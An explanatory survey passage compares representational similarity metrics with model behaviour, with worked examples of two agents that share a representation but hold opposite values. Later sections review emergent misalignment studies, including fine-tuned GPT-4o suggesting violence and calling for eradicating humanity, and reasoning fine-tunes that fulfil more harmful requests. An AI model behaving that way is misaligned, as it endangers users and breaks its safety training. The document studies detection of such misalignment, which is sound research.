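| Random start of image classifiers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

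The third row is the best evidence for the metrics. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different random seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences. On pairs where the second sentence reuses the first one's words but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The metrics used only activity on ordinary sentences, yet their scores partly predicted which models would fail on the misleading ones. Projection-weighted CCA made the best predictions, so some of its sensitivity to random seeds, which had looked like a fault, reflected real differences in behaviour.

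The results in the last three rows are discouraging. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little among those models for the metrics to detect the differences. Even so, the scores overall track large differences, such as those between early and late layers, much better than differences between networks that are already alike. Claims about shared concepts usually concern two capable systems, which may already be alike.

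### Twenty-four metrics on six tests

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 metrics, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare scores with the outputs of ten models that differ only in their random seeds. The other four use differences that the researchers created. In one, they trained groups of five models on data with a shortcut, an added feature that matched the correct label always, part of the time, or only by chance, depending on the group. Two models from the same group should then score as more similar than two from different groups.

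The next table covers one architecture and dataset from each domain. The output-difference figures are rank correlations between the metric's scores and how much the models' output probabilities differ. For shortcuts, 1 means the metric ranked every same-group pair above every mixed pair. The shared-neighbour measure divides the number of neighbours two lists share by the number that appear in either list.

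| Metric | Output difference: graphs | Text | Images | Shortcuts: graphs | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Shared neighbours | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

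The shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether two models use the same concepts. All five metrics did almost perfectly on images, but none did well on text. The image result also depends on favourable conditions, because the shortcuts on the test inputs were random and no longer matched the labels. When Dujmović and colleagues left carefully placed pixels on the test images, RSA could barely distinguish networks that relied on different features.

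Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. On the graph data, two versions of Procrustes had correlations of 0.63 and −0.18 with output differences, although they differ only in whether they first scale both representations to the same overall size.

The correlations are uncertain because ten models make only 45 pairs, and the pairs aren't independent, since each model appears in nine of them. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tries new metrics on the same benchmark, still describes their performance as "very task-dependent". Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns, and that two models with identical behaviour could differ internally.

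### What counts as behaviour

Accuracy is a crude description of behaviour, because two networks can each get 80 per cent of images right and fail on different ones. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 image networks on 20 datasets by which images each got right, which categories it confused and how confident it was.

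Procrustes had the highest correlation with behavioural similarity, at 0.70, followed by CKA at 0.66, RSA at 0.53, linear predictivity at 0.30 and CCA at 0.22. The order was similar for how well each metric separated trained networks from untrained ones. This was measured with d′, the gap between the average scores of two kinds of pair in units of the scores' spread, which was 3.73 for Procrustes but only 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Linear predictivity did poorly here because regression is flexible enough that trained networks can predict the activity of untrained ones well.

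The metrics also correlated less with one another (0.58 on average) than the behavioural measures did (0.85).

Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, separated convolutional networks from transformers better than any other metric tested, with a d′ of 1.61. No behavioural measure separated the two families with a d′ above 0.61. Soft matching could therefore help identify a model's family, but the differences it detects may have little effect on behaviour.

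One reason to read the correlation of 0.70 cautiously is that the behaviour in this study came from new linear readouts that the researchers trained on each network's activity. It therefore shows what a decoder can extract from that activity, which may differ from what the network itself does. Networks A and C, which have identical hidden activity but opposite readout weights for colour, would count as behaving alike. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* avoids this problem by disabling groups of units, measuring the effect on the network's own performance, and checking whether the metrics track that effect.

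The other reason is the mix of trained and untrained networks. Suppose a test has 15 trained networks and 4 untrained ones. Of the 171 possible pairs, 105 consist of two trained networks. If those 105 pairs behave more alike than the rest by an average of two standard deviations, a "metric" that scored pairs only by whether both networks were trained would have a correlation of 0.70 with behaviour, even though it couldn't distinguish one trained pair from another. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on coarse distinctions and didn't fully explore finer ones.

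### Language models

Some recent results on language models are the opposite of what one would expect. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In their core group of 14, CKA between two models averaged 0.951 on problems they answered differently and 0.906 on problems they answered the same way. The average was highest, at 0.959, on problems both models got wrong.

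The number of problems varied between conditions, however, and standard CKA rises as the number of inputs falls, so sample size could explain some of this difference. Sample size is less of a problem in a related comparison, where CKA was 0.897 on 201 problems that most of the models failed and 0.830 on 224 that most of them solved. A nearest-neighbour measure showed the same pattern. But the pattern was clear only in science and truthfulness. It was negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, which would make successful models more similar, though they call this explanation post hoc.

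The comparison with untrained models is harder to dismiss. Pairs of models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained pairs averaged 0.612. A high CKA between two language models can therefore come from their architecture rather than from training.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used RSA to compare 16 language models. RSA was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 0.5 per cent of the other's neighbours in either model. Part of the drop may occur because correlations usually fall when data cover a narrower range, although Wu and Khosla construct artificial examples in which agreement on close pairs is higher than overall agreement. Whatever the cause, the overall score is weak evidence of whether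 two models draw the same fine distinctions.

They also compared one model's responses to intact sentences with another's responses to altered ones. Changing what words like "not" and "every" apply to (the sentence's logical scope) reduced agreement much more than changing who did what to whom. Either change can reverse the right answer to a question about the sentence.

How well a model's hidden activity matches its behaviour also depends on how researchers elicit the behaviour. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, used RSA to compare eight language models' word choices with their hidden activity, over 5,000 nouns. In one task the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16, and in the other it freely produced five associated words. The forced choices matched the hidden activity substantially better. The researchers' explanation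 is that forced choice tests every word against every cue, while free association produces lists with little overlap. A weak correlation between activity and behaviour may therefore result from a poor measurement of behaviour.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between the CKA of two language models and their behaviour when they interact, under four variants of CKA and two ways of combining layers.

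### Agreement among measures of human-likeness

Scores that compare models with people or animals depend on the choice of recordings or judgements as well as the formula. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 such scores, most of them from Brain-Score, across 80 vision models. The average correlation between scores was only 0.198, and some brain-based scores correlated negatively with behavioural ones. Models' scores for predicting people's odd-one-out choices were more closely related to their match with V1, an early visual area, than to their other behavioural scores.

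Ahlert and colleagues conclude that human-likeness has several dimensions, which assumes that all the scores are sound. Noise is another possible explanation. Han and colleagues found that many networks' brain scores differ by only a few hundredths, so small errors can change how the models rank.

Brain-Score's overall score is the mean of a brain score and a behavioural score, which hides the disagreement between them. The behavioural scores vary more, so they largely determine the ranking. The two models with the highest overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the brain score. Averaging each model's ranks instead of its scores produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.47 with the original.

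### From many models to one pair

Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that Ding and colleagues report, has a convenient interpretation. Pick two models at random and ask which is closer to the reference. If there are no ties, the metric and the behaviour give the same answer with probability

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

The figure for CKA is about 87 per cent when the models differ in layer depth, 66 per cent when they differ only in fine-tuning seed, and 54 per cent on the numerical reasoning test. For Procrustes, it is 70 per cent when the models differ only in fine-tuning seed.

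The highest correlation with behaviour in Bo and colleagues' study, 0.70, leaves about half the variance in behaviour unexplained. If the relation is linear and equally tight throughout, the standard deviation of behavioural similarity among pairs with the same score is still about 71 per cent of that in the whole collection. The correlation supports the claim that higher-scoring pairs in such a collection behave more alike on average. That can justify using a metric to choose models for closer study, but comparing outputs directly is a better way to test a claim about two particular networks.

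The correlation also applies only to pairs like those in the collection. A network and a brain differ in far more ways than two image classifiers do, so a correlation across classifiers is little guide to how far to trust a score between a network and a brain. The correlation across ordinary networks also no longer applies if someone has optimized the score itself, as Davari and colleagues did.

### Choosing a metric for a hypothesis

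Sensitivity to small components can help a metric on one test and hurt it on another. Projection-weighted CCA is sensitive to them, so it detects their deletion early, but its score also changes when a new random start alters them. CKA mostly ignores small components, which makes it better at matching layers and worse at detecting lost information. A metric can do well on both tests only if it distinguishes the small components that matter from those that don't, and the activity alone doesn't always contain enough information to do this.

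Many researchers therefore argue that the hypothesis should determine the metric. You and colleagues recommend stating which relations between inputs a metric preserves before interpreting a rise in its score as convergence. Regression tested on new inputs is reasonable if the hypothesis is that a later area could read out the same information. Procrustes or CKA is more suitable for hypotheses about the overall arrangement of inputs, and a matching method is more suitable for hypotheses about individual units. Bo and colleagues favour metrics that track behaviour, but they agree that a metric need not reproduce behavioural similarity exactly, because networks can implement the same behaviour in different ways.

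The benchmarks don't control how much spare capacity the networks have, so they don't test Yamins and Nayebi's claim that the choice of metric matters little for economical solutions to hard tasks.

A well-chosen metric also can't correct a poor choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels, whose acoustic arrangement can be measured without using a model. They used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech with that arrangement in 15 languages. Pretrained models scored 0.0545 higher than simple acoustic features on average. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average. These choices altered the ranking of the languages but not the ranking of the models.

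## What can a similarity score say about values?

Most tests that compare similarity scores with behaviour measure behaviour as accuracy on a task with a right answer. A system's values matter when it has to trade one outcome against another, for example when the more profitable of two plans would hurt someone. Two systems can represent such plans identically and still rank them in opposite orders.

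### Two agents with the same representation

Suppose agents A and B pass their options through identical first layers with two units. One unit responds to how much harm an option would do, and the other to how much gain it would bring. Option 1 produces the activity (1, 3) and option 2 produces (0, 2). Each agent then values an option by taking a weighted sum:

$$v_A=-5\cdot\text{harm}+\text{gain},\qquad v_B=5\cdot\text{harm}+\text{gain}$$

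A assigns option 1 a value of −2 and option 2 a value of 2, so it picks option 2. B assigns them values of 8 and 2, so it picks option 1.

Two options are too few for a meaningful score, since RSA would have only one distance per agent. Adding the options (1, 2) and (0, 3) gives every combination of two levels of harm and two of gain. The agents' activity matrices are still identical, so RSA, CKA and the R² of a linear regression are all 1. Stitching also succeeds completely, because a stitch that copies its input can connect B's first layer to A's readout, and the combined agent makes A's choice every time. The combined agent's caution comes entirely from A's weights, so it would be wrong to conclude that B avoids harm.

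In earlier examples, such as the network that relied on a single pixel, a high score was misleading because the systems used different features. Here the agents share a concept. Both represent harm and use that representation to choose, and B couldn't seek out harm without representing it. The agents get a high score, carry the same information and use the same concepts, but their values differ because of their readouts, which don't affect the score.

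### Comparing the layer that ranks the options

Comparing a later layer, where each agent has already combined harm and gain into a valuation, can still give a high similarity score when the agents disagree. Across the four options, the correlation between the two agents' valuations is −0.92, and the agents rank four of the six pairs of options in opposite orders. But CKA between the valuations is 0.85, because for single units CKA is the squared correlation, which drops the minus sign. Regression also gives 0.85, and RSA with Spearman's correlation gives 0.45.

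If B's weights were (5, −1), its valuations would be the exact opposite of A's, and all three scores would be perfect. The same problem can arise in a layer with many units, because reversing one direction of activity is a reflection, which leaves linear CKA, Euclidean RSA and Procrustes distance unchanged. Even a stitch with a single weight could multiply B's original valuations by −1, which would raise their agreement with A's from two of the six pairs to four. Moving to a later layer therefore helps only if the researcher keeps track of the sign, for example by comparing the valuations or choices directly.

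The result also depends on the inputs. Suppose there are many options, half with a gain of 2 and half with a gain of 3, regardless of whether they are harmful. The table shows how the result changes as harmful options become rarer.

| Share of options that are harmful | Correlation between valuations | CKA between valuations | Random pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.92 | 0.85 | 50% |
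| 10% | −0.80 | 0.64 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.2% |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

CKA is 0.85 when the agents disagree about half of all pairs and zero when they disagree about only 2 per cent, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement. The agents also make the same choices when none of the options is harmful. A test set of everyday requests may be similar, with few or no inputs on which the two systems' values conflict. To find such inputs, a researcher needs some idea of how the systems' values might differ.

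Real networks also don't have a labelled valuation layer. Usama and Chang split each language model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct, then computed CKA separately before and after that point. Researchers could use a similar probe to find where a model's choice becomes predictable, but CKA in the later layers would still not detect a reversed sign.

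### Do human-like representations help a system learn human values?

Sharing people's concepts could make their values easier for a model to learn. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using simulated agents and short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. One group of people rated how similar the actions were to each other. Another group rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness.

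The researchers also made similarity tables from 20 language models. For 16, they used the distances between the models' embeddings of the descriptions. They asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate how related two actions were. They used RSA to compare each table with the human one. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest, so none was especially human-like.

Each simulated agent received one of these tables and could not change it. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions, and its reward was people's average rating of that action plus some noise. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further learning. An action counted as bad if people rated it below 50.

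The next table shows how the human-likeness of a model's similarity table correlated with the agent's results. If human-like similarity tables help, the correlation should be positive for the average rating of the chosen actions and negative for the number of bad actions.

| Scale | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
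|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Human-like tables clearly helped agents generalize to new actions on most of the scales. The exception was difficulty, which is hardly a value. The evidence that these tables made learning safer is weaker. On four of the ten scales, including morality, agents with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra actions had ratings just below 50, while severely bad actions became much rarer.

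Two further experiments support the idea that similarity itself made the difference. In the first, the researchers gradually blended each model's table with the human one, and the agents improved for every model. In the second, agents that learned morality with the full human table took about 18 bad actions in 1,000 steps when tested on new actions, compared with 438 for agents that learned with a table based only on the length of the descriptions.

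### Learning values and having them

The mathematics behind the experiment shows where the agents' values come from. In the researchers' theoretical analysis, an agent predicts the ratings of new actions as

$$\hat y=K_*^\top K^{-1}y$$

Here K contains the similarities among the actions the agent has tried, K<sub>*</sub> contains their similarities to the new actions, and y contains people's ratings. Only y determines which actions are good. Replacing y with −y reverses every prediction, so an agent with the same human-like similarities could learn the opposite values from the same number of examples.

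In the length experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for choosing long descriptions, and an agent with the human similarity table earned an average of 70 out of 100 while learning. Its human-like similarities didn't prevent it from learning a goal unrelated to morality. In a separate set of more than 2,300 simulations, Wynn and colleagues computed the similarity table from the actions' morality scores. If similarity depends only on how far apart two scores are, reversing all the scores leaves the table unchanged.

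One of the experiments came closer to testing whether models with human-like representations already have human-like values. The researchers asked nine language models for their own moral ratings and compared these with people's. The more human-like a model's similarities were, the smaller its squared difference from the human ratings tended to be, but the correlation was only −0.149, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variance. When the same models chose actions directly, most of them almost never chose a bad one. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences had already brought these models close to the best possible performance, which would make any relationship harder to detect.

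Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for aligning a system's values with people's, which fits the evidence. But the experiments cover only 50 actions, and the ratings are averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

### Why shared concepts still matter for setting goals

Anyone who gives an AI system a goal has to rely on distinctions the system can represent. In the two-agent example, a designer who wanted B to have A's values would need only two examples, A's valuations of options 1 and 2, because these determine both weights. Option 2 has no harm and a gain of 2, so its value of 2 means the weight on gain is 1. Given that weight, the value of option 1 means the weight on harm is −5.

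This works only because the first layer represents harm. Suppose it instead represented gain and the number of complaints an option would cause. If harmful options always led to complaints in the training examples, the agent would seem to learn to avoid harm. The mistake would show only when an option did harm without causing complaints. Evidence that a system represents harm roughly as people do would therefore be useful, even if it didn't show whether the system avoids harm. But with the same representation, two examples could just as easily give A the opposite values, those of B.

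### Models that become broadly harmful

Researchers can test this on real models by studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

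Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The misalignment largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

A model fine-tuned in this way keeps its architecture and most of what it learned earlier, so it probably still has the same concepts. A similarity score that tracked values should distinguish it from both the original model and a control model fine-tuned on harmless data.

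In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The base version had only its initial training, the instruct version had learned to follow instructions safely, and the misaligned version was the instruct model fine-tuned on insecure code. At each layer, Giordani subtracted the base model's average activity from the instruct model's to get an "alignment direction" and measured how far each model's activity lay along it.

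In the early layers, the misaligned model was similar to the instruct model, but in deeper layers it became more similar to the base model. The base and misaligned models also assigned similar probabilities to a harmful reply, to which the instruct model assigned a low probability. Giordani concludes that fine-tuning had worn away the earlier safety training rather than created new harmful behaviour.

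The projection supports this only partly, because it measures a single direction. If the base model is at 0 along the direction and the instruct model at 1, a misaligned model at 0.4 looks partly reverted even if it has moved much farther in some other direction. The measurement also used insecure code as its input, so the drift could reflect learning to write such code. A control model fine-tuned on the same code with the harmless explanation would help test this.

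*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether misaligned models behave like pretrained ones. It scored the harmlessness of answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from those of the pretrained models. The correlation across questions averaged 0.30, so a pretrained model's score on a question only slightly predicted the misaligned model's score.

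The researchers used only a model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards. This is much more specific than an overall similarity score because they trained a predictor on harmlessness itself.

### A concept that was already there

Nadaf's results suggest that misaligned models may use a distinction they already had. Nadaf had an aligned model with 14 billion parameters process the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activity gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

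Directions for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, but about 82 per cent of the shared reckless-or-cautious directions lay outside the style directions. Misaligned models from separate fine-tuning runs also shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance. The study covers only one model, but the findings fit the example of A and B. The aligned model could already distinguish reckless speakers from cautious ones, and fine-tuning changed which kind it imitated.

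In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single direction in the final layer separated aligned from misaligned activity with 99.6 per cent accuracy across four models. But the study measured behaviour by how often code appeared in answers to questions that weren't about coding, which may have little to do with values.

CKA can miss this kind of difference entirely because it first centres each unit's activity. If fine-tuning added the same vector to a layer's activity for every prompt, CKA at that layer would be exactly 1, even if a linear classifier could tell the two models apart every time. Euclidean RSA would also give a perfect score. Such a shift could still greatly affect behaviour, since Nadaf made the aligned model give misaligned answers by injecting activity along the directions for reckless speakers.

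### The closest direct measurement with CKA

Searches of recent preprints found no CKA or RSA scores comparing an emergently misaligned model with its aligned original, and projections onto a single direction are no substitute. The closest result, on a related problem, is in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that became less safe after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. Unlike in emergent misalignment, the training data contained nothing harmful.

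They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. The share of harmful requests that the smaller model fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent, and for the larger model it rose from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers then used CKA to measure how much each layer had changed on harmful prompts, and divided this by how much it had changed on harmless ones:

$$r=\frac{\text{CKA distance between the two versions on harmful prompts}}{\text{CKA distance between them on harmless prompts}}$$

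In the smaller model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of 36. In the larger model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in a group of middle layers and below 1 in most of the later ones. Comparing two kinds of prompt is a good design because it partly controls for the general effects of fine-tuning, which can be large. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CKA between pretrained and fine-tuned models changed most in the later layers for every model and task tested. A drop in similarity in the later layers is therefore not by itself a sign of changed values.

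The ratio doesn't show how similar the two versions were. If CKA distance is 1 minus CKA, scores of 0.977 on harmful prompts and 0.99 on harmless ones would give a ratio of 2.3, and so would scores of 0.54 and 0.80.

Zhu and colleagues learned more from two linear probes. One classified prompts as harmful or harmless, and its accuracy was still 0.98 after fine-tuning. The other predicted whether a model would refuse, and after fine-tuning it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognized harmful requests but no longer acted on this.

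The first part of that conclusion is well supported, though a probe shows only that the information is available. The second part is too strong, since both fine-tuned models still fulfilled only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful requests. Even so, the results resemble the two-agent example, because the models retained information about harm while their choices changed. The effect did not appear in two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, or in the Gemma and Ministral models tested.

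### Do internal signatures follow behaviour?

If a change inside a model reliably accompanied misalignment, researchers could use it as a warning even without understanding it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change by repeatedly misaligning and realigning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained it alternately on risky and safe financial advice, updating only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model.

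Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in the adapter's weights when misalignment appeared. To look for this turn, Rao and colleagues compared the weights at step t with those five steps before and after:

$$\cos\big(w_{t+5}-w_t,\;w_{t-5}-w_t\big)$$

The measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. It spiked around step 200 of the first misaligning phase, but the share of misaligned answers didn't change correspondingly. No similar spike appeared in the later phases, where the measure rose and fell in waves whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the training updates was no more reliable an indicator.

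The behaviour itself was fragile. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model almost completely, and it then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

These results cast doubt on one proposed signature, but they do not test RSA or CKA. The researchers compared weights over the course of training, whereas RSA and CKA compare activity in response to the same inputs. The study also used only one model.

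Other signatures have been inconsistent too. Zhu and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each model's activity along a direction that separates refusing from complying. In the 7-billion-parameter model, activity moved away from refusal in every layer they studied. In the smaller model, the movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged almost zero, although harmful behaviour increased by a similar amount in both models. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with a harmless explanation. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than the controls, and possibly fewer.

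Part of the problem may be how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and scored eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. An internal signature might correlate strongly with one of these behaviours but only weakly with the overall rate.

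Causal studies have found more consistent links. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), for example, found in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that restoring five components to their original state reduced misaligned answers in each of three models. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Some think it strengthens a harmful persona the model already had, while others attribute the effects to the intent implied by the training data or to the training process itself.

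## Which other tests bear on shared concepts and values?

Similarity scores compare the activity that two systems produce on inputs chosen in advance. They don't measure which differences between inputs each system ignores, whether it uses what it represents, or what it chooses when its goals conflict. Other tests address these gaps by building new inputs, altering the activity, or giving a system an unfamiliar choice.

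### Do people recognize a network's metamers?

Two physically different inputs are metamers for a system if they produce the same response at some stage of it. In colour vision, for example, different mixtures of light can look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. As in invariance-aware stitching, they adjusted random noise until a layer responded almost exactly as it did to a natural image or sound. They checked that the network put the metamer in the same class as the original, and that the layer's responses to the two matched far more closely than its responses to random pairs of natural inputs. They then asked people to classify the metamers.

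If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognize things, people should be able to recognize its metamers. The researchers tested whether people could recognize a metamer, not whether it looked identical to the original, because people notice many differences that don't affect what an object is.

People chose among 16 categories for images and 793 words for speech. They usually recognized metamers made from early layers. They did little better than chance on metamers from the last layers of standard image networks, many of which looked like noise, although the networks classified these as easily as natural images. People also struggled with late-layer metamers from networks trained without labels or on stylized photographs. Training on adversarial examples made late-layer metamers easier to recognize, but they were still harder than natural images.

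Four of the first five image networks tested ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a benchmark of brain prediction at the time. Across 26 image models, Brain-Score results did not correlate significantly with how well people recognized the metamers, once Feather and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. The brain scores varied little between models, but both measures were reliable enough that the correlation for inferior temporal cortex could have reached about 0.92. For 17 auditory models, the correlation across the whole auditory cortex was −0.06, and RSA led to similar conclusions. A high brain score is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores the same differences as people.

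Other networks generally couldn't recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers either, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Individual people might have peculiarities too, but this way of making metamers requires access to all of a system's parameters and responses, which nobody has for a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, because some changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks. *MAME* describes a method that uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

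Passing the metamer test proves little by itself. A model that merely copied its input couldn't recognize anything, but it would pass because its only metamer for an image is the image itself. Failing is more informative because it shows that the model's representation can't fully account for human recognition, though the brain might still contain that representation among others.

### Inputs on which models disagree

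Networks that classify ordinary photographs accurately must give most of them the same labels, whatever features they use. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Its labels would match people's on typical photographs even though it used no features of the animals themselves.

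Their solution is to create images that the models classify differently. To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they start with noise and adjust the pixels to raise

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, the score is 0.8. A person who judges the image can't agree with both models, so the judgement counts against at least one of them.

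The researchers compared nine digit classifiers. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. When both models in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both models. The best predictor of people's ratings was a model that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. On the ordinary digits alone, however, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better, so testing only on those images would have favoured a different kind of model. No model accounted for all the consistent patterns in people's ratings.

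The same idea works for RSA. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, using people's judgements of how different two faces look. They adjusted a set of artificial faces to maximize

$$U=\frac16\sum_m -e^{-10\,\Delta_m}$$

If network m produced the judgements, the margin $\Delta_m$ is how well a second copy of m, trained from a different random start, predicts them, minus how well the best rival does. The exponential penalizes failures heavily, so a margin of −0.2 counts about 55 times as much as a margin of +0.2.

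Ninety people took part, 30 for each of three sets of faces. With random faces, no network was significantly better than all the others. The same was true with pairs of faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences, where all six networks came close to the noise ceiling. With the controversial faces, one network did clearly better than the other five, and it did so again on a second controversial set. It had learned to recover the three-dimensional shape and surface of a face from a picture. But its training faces came from the same software as the test faces, which may have given it an advantage.

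Controversial inputs can also be sentences. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) showed people pairs of sentences on which language models disagreed and asked which sentence in each pair was more probable. In every controversial condition, people's preferences were consistent in ways that the models did not predict.

These tests are designed to exaggerate differences between models, so a low score on controversial inputs doesn't mean that a model is a poor match in general. They can also miss a flaw that all the models share, because an image that every model gets wrong in the same way isn't controversial.

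### Changing the activity

Neither method shows which parts of a system's activity lead to its answer. To find out, researchers can change the activity while the system runs and see whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. This test distinguishes the two agents that represent harm and gain identically. RSA and CKA gave them perfect scores, but raising the harm unit's activity by 1 lowers the cautious agent's valuation of an option by 5 and raises the other agent's by 5.

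In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied this approach to versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction of activity. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on questions that elicit harmful answers. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activity and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment.

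The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The researchers kept each intervention weak enough that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. This guards against breaking the model, but coherent answers can still come from activity that the model would never produce by itself.

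The increase in the feature also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. But models trained on insecure code mentioned control and privacy violations more often, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice, and different features became active in the two groups. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. So two models can share a feature that affects their choices and still differ in which harmful things they do.

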